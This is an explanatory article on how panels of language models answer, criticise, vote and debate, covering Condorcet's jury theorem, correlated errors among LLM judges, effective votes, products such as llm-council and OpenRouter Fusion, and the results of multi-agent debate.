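# Deliberation and voting among language models: methods, biases and effect on answer quality

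## How several language models answer, criticise and vote

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Usually a user asks one model a question and gets one answer. Some systems instead ask several models, or the same model several times, and let each one read and criticise what the others wrote. They then choose a final answer by vote or ranking, or have one model write a new answer from all the others. The participating models, which may be copies of one model, are called the panel. An answer that a member proposes, before any selection, is called a candidate answer.

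Researchers have published on panels of language models since at least 2023, and several companies now sell them. As with juries and second opinions in medicine, the idea is that members make different mistakes, so comparing their answers should expose some of those mistakes. Each extra member or round of reading takes more computation, so the practical question is whether a panel does better than one strong model using the same amount.

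### Sampling, self-consistency and LLM judges

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In a process called sampling, the software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. Because each token depends on all the earlier ones, one different pick early in a calculation can change the final result. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token.

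Even then, the answers vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this variation to server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round at each step, so the order can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Much smaller differences can change which token has the highest probability.

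Self-consistency uses this variation by sampling one model many times on the same question and taking the most frequent answer. *ART* (2026), a paper on checking claims, credits the method to Wang and colleagues (2022). It needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Counting doesn't work for reports of several pages, because no two will match word for word.

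An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads one or more answers and returns a score, a ranking or a choice. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used one to grade long research answers in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. Their judge received the task, one answer without its author's name, and all the grading criteria for that task, which numbered between 16 and 77. For each criterion, it returned a whole number from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present) and a short reason. LLM judges make it practical to grade hundreds of long answers, but earlier studies cited by Wu and colleagues found that an answer's position and wordiness also affect the verdict.

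### The four steps

Most panels follow some version of one procedure: independent answers, criticism or revision, a vote or ranking, and a final answer.

Each member first receives only the question and returns a candidate answer, usually with its reasoning. *ARLArena* (2026), a paper on training models to act as agents, formalises this step as $c_i^{(0)} = A_i(x)$, where $c_i^{(0)}$ is member $i$'s first answer to question $x$. The program then checks whether more than half of the members agree, and stops if they do. *ARLArena* specifies an odd number of members to prevent ties, although three members can still give three different answers.

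If no majority exists, each member sees the question together with the other candidate answers and returns a criticism, a revised answer, or both. Repeating this over several rounds is called multi-agent debate. Systems differ in what they pass between members. *ARLArena* passes on the members' reasoning and a list of candidate answers from which the program has removed duplicates, so the list does not show how many members back each answer, though the reasoning might. In the debate prompts of *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), debaters reason in private and output only an answer, so critics cannot examine the reasoning behind it. *EdgeJury* (2026), a system of small models, has a single round of review to save time. It uses different models as reviewers on the grounds that a model may fail to notice its own errors and a different one is more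 likely to catch them.

The members then vote. In the simplest form, the program counts their latest answers without showing them anything new. The leading answer has a majority if more than half the members gave it, and a plurality otherwise. When answers are too long to count this way, each member sees all the candidates and returns a favourite or a full ranking.

The last step produces the text that the user reads. The program may return the winning answer, or a judge may pick one. In other designs, a chairman, which is a model that sees the question, all the candidates and any rankings, writes a new answer. Coverage is the share of questions on which at least one member has the right answer, and no method that only selects among candidates can score above it. A chairman could in principle do so by combining correct parts of two candidates or by solving the problem afresh. For long answers,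 coverage applies more to individual points than to whole questions. Wu and colleagues counted the criteria that exactly one of three candidates met, and their system's final answer kept about half of them.

Few systems use every step. Self-consistency, for example, skips the criticism. Repeated samples can also run in parallel, whereas each round of debate must wait for the previous one, a difference that *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) stresses. For a sense of scale, *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares a majority vote over seven samples with three agents that debate for two rounds and then vote.

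### One question, four models

In an invented example, four models called North, South, East and West are asked for the original price of a coat that costs 48 dollars after a 20 percent rise and then a 20 percent cut. The right answer is 50 dollars.

North answers correctly, South and East both answer 48, and West answers 46.08. A vote at this point would select 48 by a plurality of two out of four. The question still counts towards coverage because one member answered correctly.

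Now the program sends each member the others' work. South receives this text:

> Question: The price of a coat rises by 20 percent and then falls by 20 percent, and the coat now costs 48 dollars. What was the original price? Your answer: 48, because the two changes cancel out. Other answers: (1) 50, because the price p becomes 1.2p and then 0.96p, and 48 ÷ 0.96 = 50. (2) 48, because the coat is back at its old price. (3) 46.08, because 48 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 46.08. Point out any flaws, then give your improved answer.

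South returns: "The cut applies to the raised price, so it takes off more than the rise added. 50." West returns: "I applied the changes to the final price instead of the first one. 50." East answers 48 again, repeating that equal percentages cancel. Among the revised answers, 50 gets three votes and 48 gets one.

If the designer also wants a ranking, the program replaces the names on the revised answers with the labels Response A (North), B (South), C (East) and D (West). It then asks every member to rank all four, including its own.

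| Member | First answer | Revised answer | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 | 50 | A, B, D, C |
| South | 48 | 50 | B, A, D, C |
| East | 48 | 48 | C, A, B, D |
| West | 46.08 | 50 | A, D, B, C |

Response A ranks first on two ballots and second on the other two, for an average rank of 1.5. B averages 2.25, D 3.0 and C 3.25. Three of the four members ranked their own answer first, including East, whose wrong answer, C, came last on every other ballot. C would average 4.0 if members' rankings of their own answers were excluded.

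The chairman then receives the question, the four revised answers and the four rankings, and returns: "The coat cost 50 dollars. The cut applies to the higher price, so the coat ends 4 percent below where it started." If North had dropped 50 on seeing two others agree on 48, and South and West had not worked out the problem for themselves, the correct answer would have disappeared before the vote.

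### Karpathy's llm-council

The best-known design of this kind began as a weekend project by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla. VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy* reports that he wanted to read a book with several models and wrote the software quickly, largely with AI assistants. He published it in November 2025 with a warning that he would not support it. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes his description of it as "a simple, local web app that essentially looks like ChatGPT", except that it sends the question to several companies' models at once.

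A design document for Nous, a framework for building AI agents, describes how a copy of the program works. All members answer in parallel, and if one fails to respond, the rest carry on. Each member then reads all the answers, labelled Response A, Response B and so on, writes a short assessment of each, and ends with a ranking in a fixed format that the program can read. The program averages the ranks. Finally, the chairman receives the original question, the answers and the full text of the reviews, and writes the reply.

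Members criticise the answers but never revise them, so this is not a debate. Only the chairman and the user see the criticism. Each member ranks its own answer among the others. The labels hide the models' names from the members, but the chairman sees which model wrote each answer and each review. The reviews use labels such as "Response C", but the chairman's prompt contains no key to them, so the chairman has to match labels to answers from order or content. The prompt also leaves out the average ranks, which the version that Nous proposes adds.

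Others have reused or adapted the design. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses nearly the same ranking instructions and a chairman that combines several reviews of a grant proposal into one score from 1 to 6. Wu and colleagues replaced the peer reviews with an analyst model that sorts the candidate answers' claims, agreements and conflicts into notes. A separate call to the same model then writes the final answer from the notes, without seeing the candidates. In the open-source system MassGen, agents still vote for a winner, but first they observe and build on each other's work over several cycles.

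### Commercial versions

Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, has two features that combine models. Model Council runs a GPT model and a Claude model on the same question, keeps both reports in full, and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. The user chooses between the reports. Model Council is open only to members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. In Critique, GPT writes the report and Claude then goes over it, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. A Microsoft employee posting as gauravanand announced both features in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026).

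OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many developers' models through one interface, released *Fusion* on 13 June 2026. Fusion's default panel consists of current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to the *Fusion Router* documentation, the panel answers in parallel with web search, an analyst model compares the answers without merging them, and the model that the customer called writes the reply from that analysis. A three-member panel costs roughly four to five times as much as a single answer.

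In xAI's *Multi Agent*, a beta feature, all the agents are copies of one model. Either 4 or 16 agents discuss the question, and a leader writes the answer. By default the user sees only the leader's output and tool calls, but pays for every agent's tokens.

None of these three companies describes a vote among the members. They keep the independent answers and the synthesis, but leave a single model or the customer to weigh the answers. The companies still have to decide how much weight to give agreement. OpenRouter's analyst treats points on which most models agree as higher-confidence, whereas Wu and colleagues instruct theirs that agreement among candidates does not by itself establish truth.

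### Three uses of the same machinery

The subject here is having models read each other's work to produce a better answer. Two other uses of this practice share much of the same vocabulary.

A panel of models can also be used to grade models rather than to give users better answers. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025) had 20 models answer questions about conflicts between people and then rank each other's responses. The resulting ranking of models agreed with human evaluations better than any single judge's ranking did. Grading still matters for panels that choose answers, because a judge that favours its own style will do so in both tasks.

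The other is oversight. *ART* credits the idea of AI debate to Irving and colleagues (2018), who proposed that two agents argue and a judge decide. The judge is meant to be a human or a weaker model that could not settle the question alone, and the hope is that the argument makes falsehoods easier to spot. These debaters each defend a side, whereas panel members may change their answers at any time and may have no judge. Evidence that debate helps a weak judge is therefore weak evidence that a panel of equals improves its own answers, though *ART* moves from one to the other within two sentences.

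### Where the procedure can go wrong

Members may make the same mistakes on the same questions, and then the majority is wrong. Debate may improve accuracy only slightly while increasing the number of unanimous errors, as it did in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026). A member with the right answer may also give it up because the others disagree, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* lists this among the known weaknesses of debate. If members can see earlier votes, the first few may decide the result. If they can see who wrote each answer or who won before, they may vote on that basis regardless of what the answers contain. Members may rank their own answers too high, and they may still recognise their own style when names are removed. A chairman may do worse after reading poor candidate answers than it would have done alone. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) measured 46.5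 percent accuracy without candidate answers, 41.5 percent with a weak panel's and 62.0 percent with a strong panel's. A correct answer that only one member holds can be lost at any step. One model that uses the whole panel's budget for its own reasoning may do better than the panel.

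## Majority voting on independent answers, and the limit set by shared errors

The simplest panels only count their members' independent answers, without criticism or debate. The standard argument for trusting such a count is a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Take a question with two possible answers and an odd number of voters, n, each of whom picks the right answer with probability p. The theorem rests on two assumptions. Every voter does better than a coin toss, so p is above 1/2, and the voters are independent, so that knowing one of them erred gives no clue about the others. A majority of three or more is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy climbs towards certainty as the panel grows. The formula adds up every outcome in which more than half the votes are right:

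$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here k is the number of right votes, and the bracketed term counts the ways of choosing which k voters cast them. For three voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With nine voters, a majority requires at least five right votes, and the same sum gives 90.1 percent.

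When independent voters do worse than a coin toss, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If each is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 percent of the time and a majority of nine 26.7 percent.

### When the most likely answer is wrong

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right answer can win by plurality. Suppose each voter picks the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong ones with probability 0.2. Nine independent voters then choose correctly 59.9 percent of the time, with ties broken at random. If the remaining 0.6 probability instead falls on a single wrong answer, they choose correctly only 26.7 percent of the time. Each voter is equally accurate in both cases, so the drop comes from the wrong votes being concentrated on one answer.

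As the number of votes grows, the count settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, extra votes make the error more certain. In the earlier question about the price of a coat, if the model usually assumes that a 20 percent rise and a 20 percent cut cancel out, the wrong answer of 48 dollars will win by a larger margin as the program draws more samples.

Benchmark scores can obscure this because they are averages over many questions, while the p in the theorem applies to a single question. For example, a model might be right with probability 0.9 on 60 percent of two-option questions and with probability 0.4 on the rest. Its average accuracy is 70 percent, and putting that average into Condorcet's formula gives 90.1 percent with nine votes. Its actual accuracy under majority voting is 72.4 percent with three votes and 70.6 percent with nine. With unlimited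 votes, accuracy falls to 60 percent, below that of a single sample, because the majority is then right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one.

Repeated samples from one model do satisfy the independence assumption for any single question. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that samples drawn with the same prompt and settings follow the binomial formula exactly, as long as nothing changes on the server. They also note that the vote count does not reveal when p is below one half. A panel of voters who are right 30 percent of the time produces any given split as often as a panel of voters who are right 70 percent of the time.

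### How many votes from one judge

If repeated votes remove only the randomness in a model's answers, more votes should stop helping once that randomness has averaged out. Experiments with LLM judges fit this. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 human-labelled cases in which a judge must decide whether a piece of work meets one stated requirement. The work was either a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens, or the full record of a coding agent's session, averaging about 49,400 tokens.

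For the voting test, six models judged a fixed fifth of the cases repeatedly at temperature 1. Majority voting beat a single vote by a modest margin on reports and a larger one on coding sessions. Nearly all of the improvement came within the first three to five votes. Voting had little randomness to remove, since a model's overall score on coding sessions varied between single runs with a standard deviation of only 0.25 to 1.08 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that more votes cannot correct errors that a judge makes consistently.

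*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures how the gain from extra votes levels off. It treats the majority of 50 votes by one judge as that judge's settled verdict and measures how often fewer votes give the same result. A single vote matches the settled verdict 86.6 percent of the time. Averaged over two judges, three votes are enough to match it 90 percent of the time and eleven are enough for 95 percent. These figures measure stability rather than accuracy, so a judge that gave the same wrong verdict all 50 times would score perfectly.

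### Effective votes

Replacing the copies with different models should help to the extent that different models err on different questions. The usual measure of this starts from the correlation between voters' errors. Each vote counts as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, σ² is the variance of one vote across questions, and r is the mean correlation between two voters' errors. When r is 0, one voter's errors don't help predict another's, and when r is 1, all voters err on exactly the same questions.

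The share of wrong votes in a panel of n then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

For m independent voters, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent voters whose vote share would fluctuate as much as the actual panel's:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This number is the panel's effective number of votes. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same street or village give similar answers, so ten interviews may provide only as much information as three independent ones. For nine judges with r = 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, and 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes. The effective number of votes stays below 1/r, or 2.56 in this case, no matter how many judges with the same r are added.

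Effective votes measure how much the vote share varies from question to question, and converting them into an accuracy requires a further assumption. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which found that a jury's size matters less than how much its errors depend on one another, uses the beta-binomial distribution for this. In this model, the voters' chance of being right varies between questions, and r sets how much it varies. Nine voters with an average accuracy of 70 percent and r = 0.391 then reach 73.7 percent by majority vote, compared with 90.1 percent under Condorcet's assumption of independent votes.

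Errors can correlate even among voters who have nothing in common, because some questions are harder than others. In the imaginary model above, the repeated samples are independent on each question, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.29 across all questions, so nine samples equal 2.7 effective votes. Both shared difficulty and shared misconceptions can raise r, and we can't tell from r alone how much each contributes.

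### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most thorough measurement for a mixed panel. Its nine judges came from seven families: two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026.

Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets of everyday inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. 100 people had already answered each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

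To estimate how well majority voting would have worked if the nine judges had voted independently, Kohli first measured how often each judge gives each answer, separately for items with low, moderate and high human disagreement. Kohli then simulated each item 10,000 times, drawing the nine votes independently and taking the majority each time.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation r | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
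| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Majority vote of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Prediction for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

The panel scored 8 to 22 points lower than independent voting would. It tied with its best member on MNLI and scored below it on the other two datasets. On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5 percent of the time on average. Putting that figure and r = 0.391 into the beta-binomial formula gives 70.9 percent, close to the panel's actual score of 72.0, even though the formula treats all judges as equally good and counts every answer as simply right or wrong.

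Shared errors are also visible in the votes. On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had voted independently, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. Adding judges helped little after the first few. Two judges were worth 1.45 effective votes, three 1.69, five 1.96 and nine 2.18. Removing one judge improved accuracy in six of nine cases. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors often coincided with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

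Kohli then tested three more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. Dawid–Skene, which estimates how each judge tends to err using only the pattern of agreement between judges, scored 70.7 percent on MNLI, below the plain majority, and 89.5 percent on AlphaNLI, slightly above it. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy gave 72.2 percent on MNLI and changed nothing on the other two datasets. A third method, based on portfolio theory, gives less weight to judges whose errors are correlated. It gained 0.4 points on MNLI but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. Accuracy weighting and the portfolio method both set their weights using correct answers, which a working system would not have.

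Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and raising the temperature to 0.5 barely changed the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

Some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable minority readings of ambiguous items, but ambiguity cannot be the main reason the judges err together. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third on which people disagreed most, and on average 35 percent of the people had given the panel's answer. Kohli therefore repeated the test on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is not in doubt. The nine judges again had about two effective votes (1.99), and the panel again scored below the best judge (92.7 versus 95.5 percent).

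Kohli's attempt to separate shared difficulty from shared misconceptions is less convincing. Sorting the items by human disagreement explained only 7 percent of the MNLI shortfall, and Kohli attributes most of the rest to dependence between the models. But the items people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for models, and a better measure of difficulty might explain more. The distinction hardly matters to someone running a panel, since the majority is wrong in either case.

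Drawing ten human answers per item gave 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, about twice the figures for the nine models. These human figures are probably too high, because the answer chosen by most of the same people is treated as correct. Any misconception that most of them shared would therefore count as correct and go undetected.

### Which models err together

Kohli's result concerns nine judges, whereas Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied far more models using answers from two public leaderboards: 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from HuggingFace, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often they chose the same wrong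 option.

When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. The comparison with random choice overstates how much of this agreement is specific to models, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would also converge on them. Whatever the cause, wrong votes can outvote a right answer when they concentrate on one option.

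Kim and colleagues then looked for what makes two models give the same wrong answers. Coming from the same company raised agreement on errors by 2 points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 8 on HuggingFace. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection.

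Kohli's data also suggest that the company name is a weak guide to how similar two models are. Two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for models from different companies, and the three most similar pairs all combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) attributes the similarity to training on overlapping text with similar objectives, which leaves different models with the same blind spots.

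Copies of one model make much more similar errors than different models do. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ran four small open models separately on questions that target popular misconceptions. The correlation of errors was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten voters therefore amount to 1.4 effective votes if they are copies of one model and 2.2 if they are different models. In the paper's simulated betting markets, where copies of one model could see the current price before betting, going from 5 copies to 40 left accuracy and the number of effective votes flat.

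Begin and colleagues trace part of the similarity to preference training, a late stage in which developers train a model towards whichever of two answers people or a judge preferred. They compared open models saved before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9 to 78.1 percent, so few developers would skip the stage to get a more varied panel.

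Users can undo some of the effect. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy, but raising it to 1.5 lowered accuracy by a further seven points. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no visible drawback. Adding a second model family reduced it to 0.40.

Results for recent models are more hopeful. In the rubric-checking study, the errors of two judges drawn from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16 percent on research reports and 21 percent on coding sessions. If overlap means shared errors as a share of all errors that either judge made, chance alone would produce roughly 4 and 7 percent at these judges' error rates. The correlation would then be a little over 0.2, around half of what Kohli measured. Peng and colleagues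 explain why the overlap was low. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding sessions and tended to treat optional conditions as required, while the other two were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps, so the judges could correct each other.

### When the vote loses to its best member, and when it wins

A majority vote can miss correct answers that some models on the panel gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent and the weakest 57.7. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, less than each of the top four models alone. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions.

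Manrique and colleagues attribute the gap between 84.3 and 98.4 to correlated errors. In their words, the collective "knows" the answer but no unsupervised rule recovers it. They report that on questions where models failed, the failing models picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. This supports their point about correlated errors, although a question that only one model failed would count as complete agreement and raise the figure.

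The coverage figure is much weaker evidence. If fifteen programs guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7 percent, of the questions. Some of the lone right answers in the Colombian test are probably lucky guesses, which no selection method could have told apart from the wrong answers. The only selection method used in the test was plain majority voting.

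*SynthAVE*, a paper from Amazon (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), reports the opposite result. It used a panel of language models to check labels for 12,726 products, for example whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The panel had 21 judges, made by giving seven models from seven companies three differently written prompts each. Each judge could answer correct, incorrect or unknown. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still scored about 95 percent, compared with 92.1 percent for its best member.

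Scarinci and colleagues also compared ways of building the panel. Three judges from one family with three prompts averaged 89.9 percent, while three judges from three families with one prompt averaged 91.8. The correlation was 0.53 between prompts given to the same model and 0.34 between families, which explains the difference. Seven families with a single prompt reached 93.2 percent and the full panel of 21 reached 95.2, so extra prompts still helped once the panel was diverse.

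This experiment has a flaw that favours the panel. For 88.9 percent of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label without human review because the panel agreed with it. When the panel and the label were both wrong, the panel was marked right and any judge that disagreed was marked wrong. An annotator who re-checked 400 of these unreviewed labels overturned 3 percent, which suggests that about 2 percent of all the labels are wrong in the panel's favour. The best single judge would have to be right on about three quarters of those to match the panel. A second annotator, who could not see the panel's votes, overturned only 1.2 percent, and at that rate the best judge could not match the panel. The panel's lead is probably real but smaller than three points.

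The number of effective votes does not distinguish the winning panel from the losing ones, since 2.6 is hardly more than 2.2. The members' individual accuracy is more informative. The averages below for Kohli's MNLI panel and the Colombian panel are calculated from each model's published score.

| Panel | Judges | Average member | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
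| Manrique and colleagues | 15 | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% |

In all three cases the vote beat the average member, by 4 to 10 points. It beat the best member only when that gain was larger than the best member's lead over the average. The vote gained the most in the Colombian test, but it still fell short of Gemini, which led the average by 16 points and was outvoted too often by weaker models. In SynthAVE the best judge led the average by only 4 points.

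A majority vote can be less accurate than its strongest member even when errors are fully independent. If two voters are each right 70 percent of the time on two-option questions and an expert joins them, the majority differs from the expert only when both voters contradict the expert. When two independent voters agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4 to 1, so overruling the expert improves accuracy only if the expert is right less than 84.5 percent of the time. If the two voters share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence and this threshold drops, reaching 70 percent when they always give the same answer.

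The gain from voting depends on how strongly the voters' errors correlate and on how the wrong votes are divided among the wrong labels. For 21 voters with SynthAVE's average accuracy and correlation, the beta-binomial formula gives an accuracy of about 92 percent, the same as the best judge. The actual panel scored about three points higher. The favourable labels may explain much of that difference, and the split of wrong votes between two labels may explain some of the rest.

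To find the best model on a panel, an operator needs a set of questions with known answers, similar to those the panel will face. The operator can then drop the weaker models or use the strongest alone. Without such a set, the fair comparison is between the vote and a model picked at random, which the vote beats comfortably. In the Colombian test, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models.

### Why larger panels look more divided

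So far the question has been whether the majority is right. Someone who sees the individual votes faces another difficulty, since a larger panel disagrees more often even when its majority is becoming more reliable. Sasahara and colleagues work out how often in the ideal case of independent, equally accurate voters and two possible answers. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two members are on each side, because a single dissenter could be one member's slip. For K voters with accuracy p, and q = 1 − p, the probability of a split is

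$$P_{\text{split}} = 1 - q^{K-1}(Kp+q) - p^{K-1}(Kq+p)$$

The two subtracted terms cover the cases where at most one voter is right and where at most one is wrong. For the nine voters with 70 percent accuracy, the majority is right 90.1 percent of the time, and the panel is split 80.4 percent of the time. With 20 voters who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is wrong on fewer than one in 100,000 questions, but the user still sees a split on 61 percent of questions.

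The probabilities of a right majority and of a split both approach 1 as the panel grows, at rates that depend on accuracy. The chance of a near-unanimous panel shrinks roughly like pᴷ, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly like (2√(pq))ᴷ. The two rates are equal when p = 2√(pq), or p = 4q, which is an accuracy of 80 percent. At or above 80 percent, a right majority is always more likely than a split. Below 80 percent, a split eventually becomes more likely, starting at 6 voters for 60 percent accuracy, 14 for 70 percent and 32 for 75 percent.

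These crossing points do not mark where a designer should stop adding voters, as Sasahara and colleagues stress, because accuracy continues to improve beyond them. They do matter for what an interface should show, since a user who takes every split as a sign of failure will distrust many right answers. But a narrow split deserves some doubt. With 14 voters at 70 percent accuracy, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. The paper includes no experiments with users, so it does not test whether people actually treat every split as a sign of failure.

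Real panels are split less often than the formula predicts, because their members share errors. Sasahara and colleagues suggest using the level of agreement to detect this. If a panel agrees more than independent voters would, after allowing for easy questions and differences in skill, its votes probably depend on one another. Kohli's judges all agreed on 32 percent of MNLI items, whereas nine independent voters with the same accuracy would all agree on about 3 percent of equally hard items.

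Even unanimous judges can be wrong. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 percent of the items, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if their errors were independent. In SynthAVE, by contrast, all 21 judges agreed on 36 percent of the products, and two annotators who re-checked 100 of the unanimous cases found no errors.

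## What rounds of debate add to a vote

A vote on independent answers cannot correct a mistake that most of the models share. Debate gives the models a chance to correct it before the final vote, but it can also introduce new mistakes.

### The procedure

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, set the procedure out formally. Member i's first answer to question x is $y_{i,0}$. In each later round, the program sends every member the question again, together with its own last response and those of the members it is linked to, its neighbours. The prompt presents these responses as advice and asks for an updated answer:

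$$y_{i,t} = \mathcal{D}\bigl(x;\ \{\,y_{j,t-1} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\,\}\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of members, including i, whose responses member i reads, and $\mathcal{D}$ is one revision. All members revise at the same time, so no member sees another's revision until the next round. After T rounds of revision, the program counts the latest answers and returns the most frequent one. With T = 0 this is a majority vote on the first answers, so comparing T = 0 with higher values isolates the effect of debate.

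Debate designs differ in which responses each member reads. In a fully connected debate, every member reads the responses of all the others. In a sparse debate, each member reads only some of them, for example those of its two neighbours in a ring, which shortens the prompts. In a centralised debate, one member collects the responses and writes the updated answer for each round.

### The original claim

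Du, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced this form of debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, first released in May 2023. They had three copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, each answer once and revise once. They compared the result with a single answer, with one copy checking its own work, and with a majority vote over six samples, which matched the six responses written in the debate.

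| Task | Single answer | Self-check | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | 57.7% | 67.0% | 71.1% |
| Naming a legal chess move | 29.3% | 38.8% | 36.0% | 45.2% |

Most of these scores are based on about 100 questions and have standard errors of 2 to 5 points, so a four-point lead on one task is weak evidence. But debate led on every task, and it led by 5 and 8 points on two further samples of GSM8K. Ten members who revised their answers once also beat a vote among 50 by about four points on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU.

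On some questions Du and colleagues tested, every member was wrong at first, so a vote could not have picked the right answer, but all were right after reading the others' answers. When asked for 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26, three copies of the model first answered 236, −214 and 210, then all revised to the correct 160.

Debate seems to have benefited a great deal from members seeing each other's reasoning. When they saw only each other's final answers, debate scored 77.5 percent on arithmetic, 81.6 on GSM8K and 63.0 on MMLU. Its lead over the vote shrank to 2.5 points on arithmetic and 0.6 on GSM8K, and on MMLU debate fell four points behind.

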